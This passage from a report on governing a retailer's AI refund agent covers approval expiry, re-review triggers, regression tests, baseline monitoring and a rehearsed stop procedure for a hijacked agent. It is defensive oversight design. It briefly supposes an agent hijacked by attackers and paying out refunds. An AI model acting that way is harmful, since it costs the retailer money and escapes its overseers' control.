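Kovrr prefers to trigger reviews by events rather than dates. By the time a 90-day review comes round, people have forgotten the context, whereas a new tool or data source changes the assumptions on the day it arrives. But Marín and Chaudhary argue that an agent can become unsafe even if its permissions and code stay the same, because its model, users or attackers have changed. Such changes can go unnoticed, so the retailer also needs a fixed date for review.

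An expiry date has little effect if the agent keeps working after it passes. The retailer can write the date into the rule that permits refunds, so that the engine refuses every refund after, say, 31 March unless someone renews the rule. A reminder two weeks earlier would keep the refusals from surprising customers.

The approval should also expire after a set number of runs. The signer accepted an expected 2.8 harmful actions in 20,000 runs. If there are 40,000 runs in the same period because of Christmas, the expected number doubles to 5.6, even though the agent hasn't changed.

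### Changes that need a new decision

Rozen lists five events that invalidate an approval: a new tool, a different model, a new data source, a change to the standing instructions, and a higher level of autonomy. Engineers and security staff agree on the list in writing before launch. Rozen says incidents most often involve an approved agent that changed without another review, but gives no figures.

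The list omits policy changes, which matter as much at the retailer as anything on it. The table below includes them.

| Change | What the retailer repeats before the new decision |
|---|---|
| Model, including its version and effort setting | All behavioural tests, with the held-out cases |
| Standing instructions | The same tests, with attention to refusals and handovers |
| Tool or data source | The access comparison, the coverage measurement and the worst case |
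| Policy or enforcement mode | The comparison of old and new rules, the test cases and the replay of old requests |
| Spending limit or other autonomy | The risk estimate, the worst case and the choice of signer |

Correcting a typing error in the instructions might need only an automatic run of the tests, rather than a meeting. In an emergency, staff should be able to tighten a rule at once and have it reviewed the next day, since waiting could cost money. The review is still necessary because the tightened rule may be turning away customers who are owed a refund. Loosening a rule can wait for a signature.

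Wang and colleagues test model changes fairly cheaply by rerunning their replications on each new model and counting a regression if the new model makes a mistake that earlier models avoided. Rerunning the set costs between $0.54 and $47, depending on the model. The retailer could rebuild each of its own incidents in the same way, once with the hazard and once without. A few sessions without harm would prove little, though, because by their method the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is still about 20% after 15 such sessions and about 11% after 30.

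People will sometimes forget to report a change. The fingerprint check that Kaptein and colleagues propose would catch an edited definition. Rozen adds automatic monitoring that compares the agent's behaviour with the approved baseline, which could also catch a provider's silent model update if the behaviour shifts enough.

### A stop that works

In the Binance attack, the first five transfers took four minutes, and the last went out nearly four hours after the first. The exchange suspended withdrawals, but that alone could not stop every unauthorised transfer, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). Staff had to develop new procedures for revoking permissions during the attack. Binance did get about $2.85 billion frozen.

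The retailer can calculate how much it would lose before it stops a hijacked agent. If a refund agent pays out $200 a minute, the retailer loses $2,000 if stopping it takes ten minutes and $48,000 if it takes four hours. A daily limit of $5,000 would cap the loss, provided that the attacker cannot change the limit.

Refunds may still go out after the chat window is switched off, because some may already be in a queue and the agent's credential may still work. A useful rehearsal starts with several $20 refunds in progress on dummy orders. One person gives the order to stop, and a colleague measures the time until the payment system rejects the agent's credential and the last queued refund is either cancelled or complete. The approval should state that time. Rozen warns against a plan that begins with engineers redeploying the software, and wants whoever is on call at 2 a.m. to have the instructions.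 That person must be allowed to stop the agent without first finding the head of returns.

Staff will hesitate to stop the agent if that leaves more than 300 customers a day with nobody to talk to, so the retailer needs a fallback, such as a form that collects refund requests until the returns desk can deal with them. The person on call can stop the agent without asking anyone, but only the signer should be able to restart it, after reviewing what went wrong and whether the original approval still applies.
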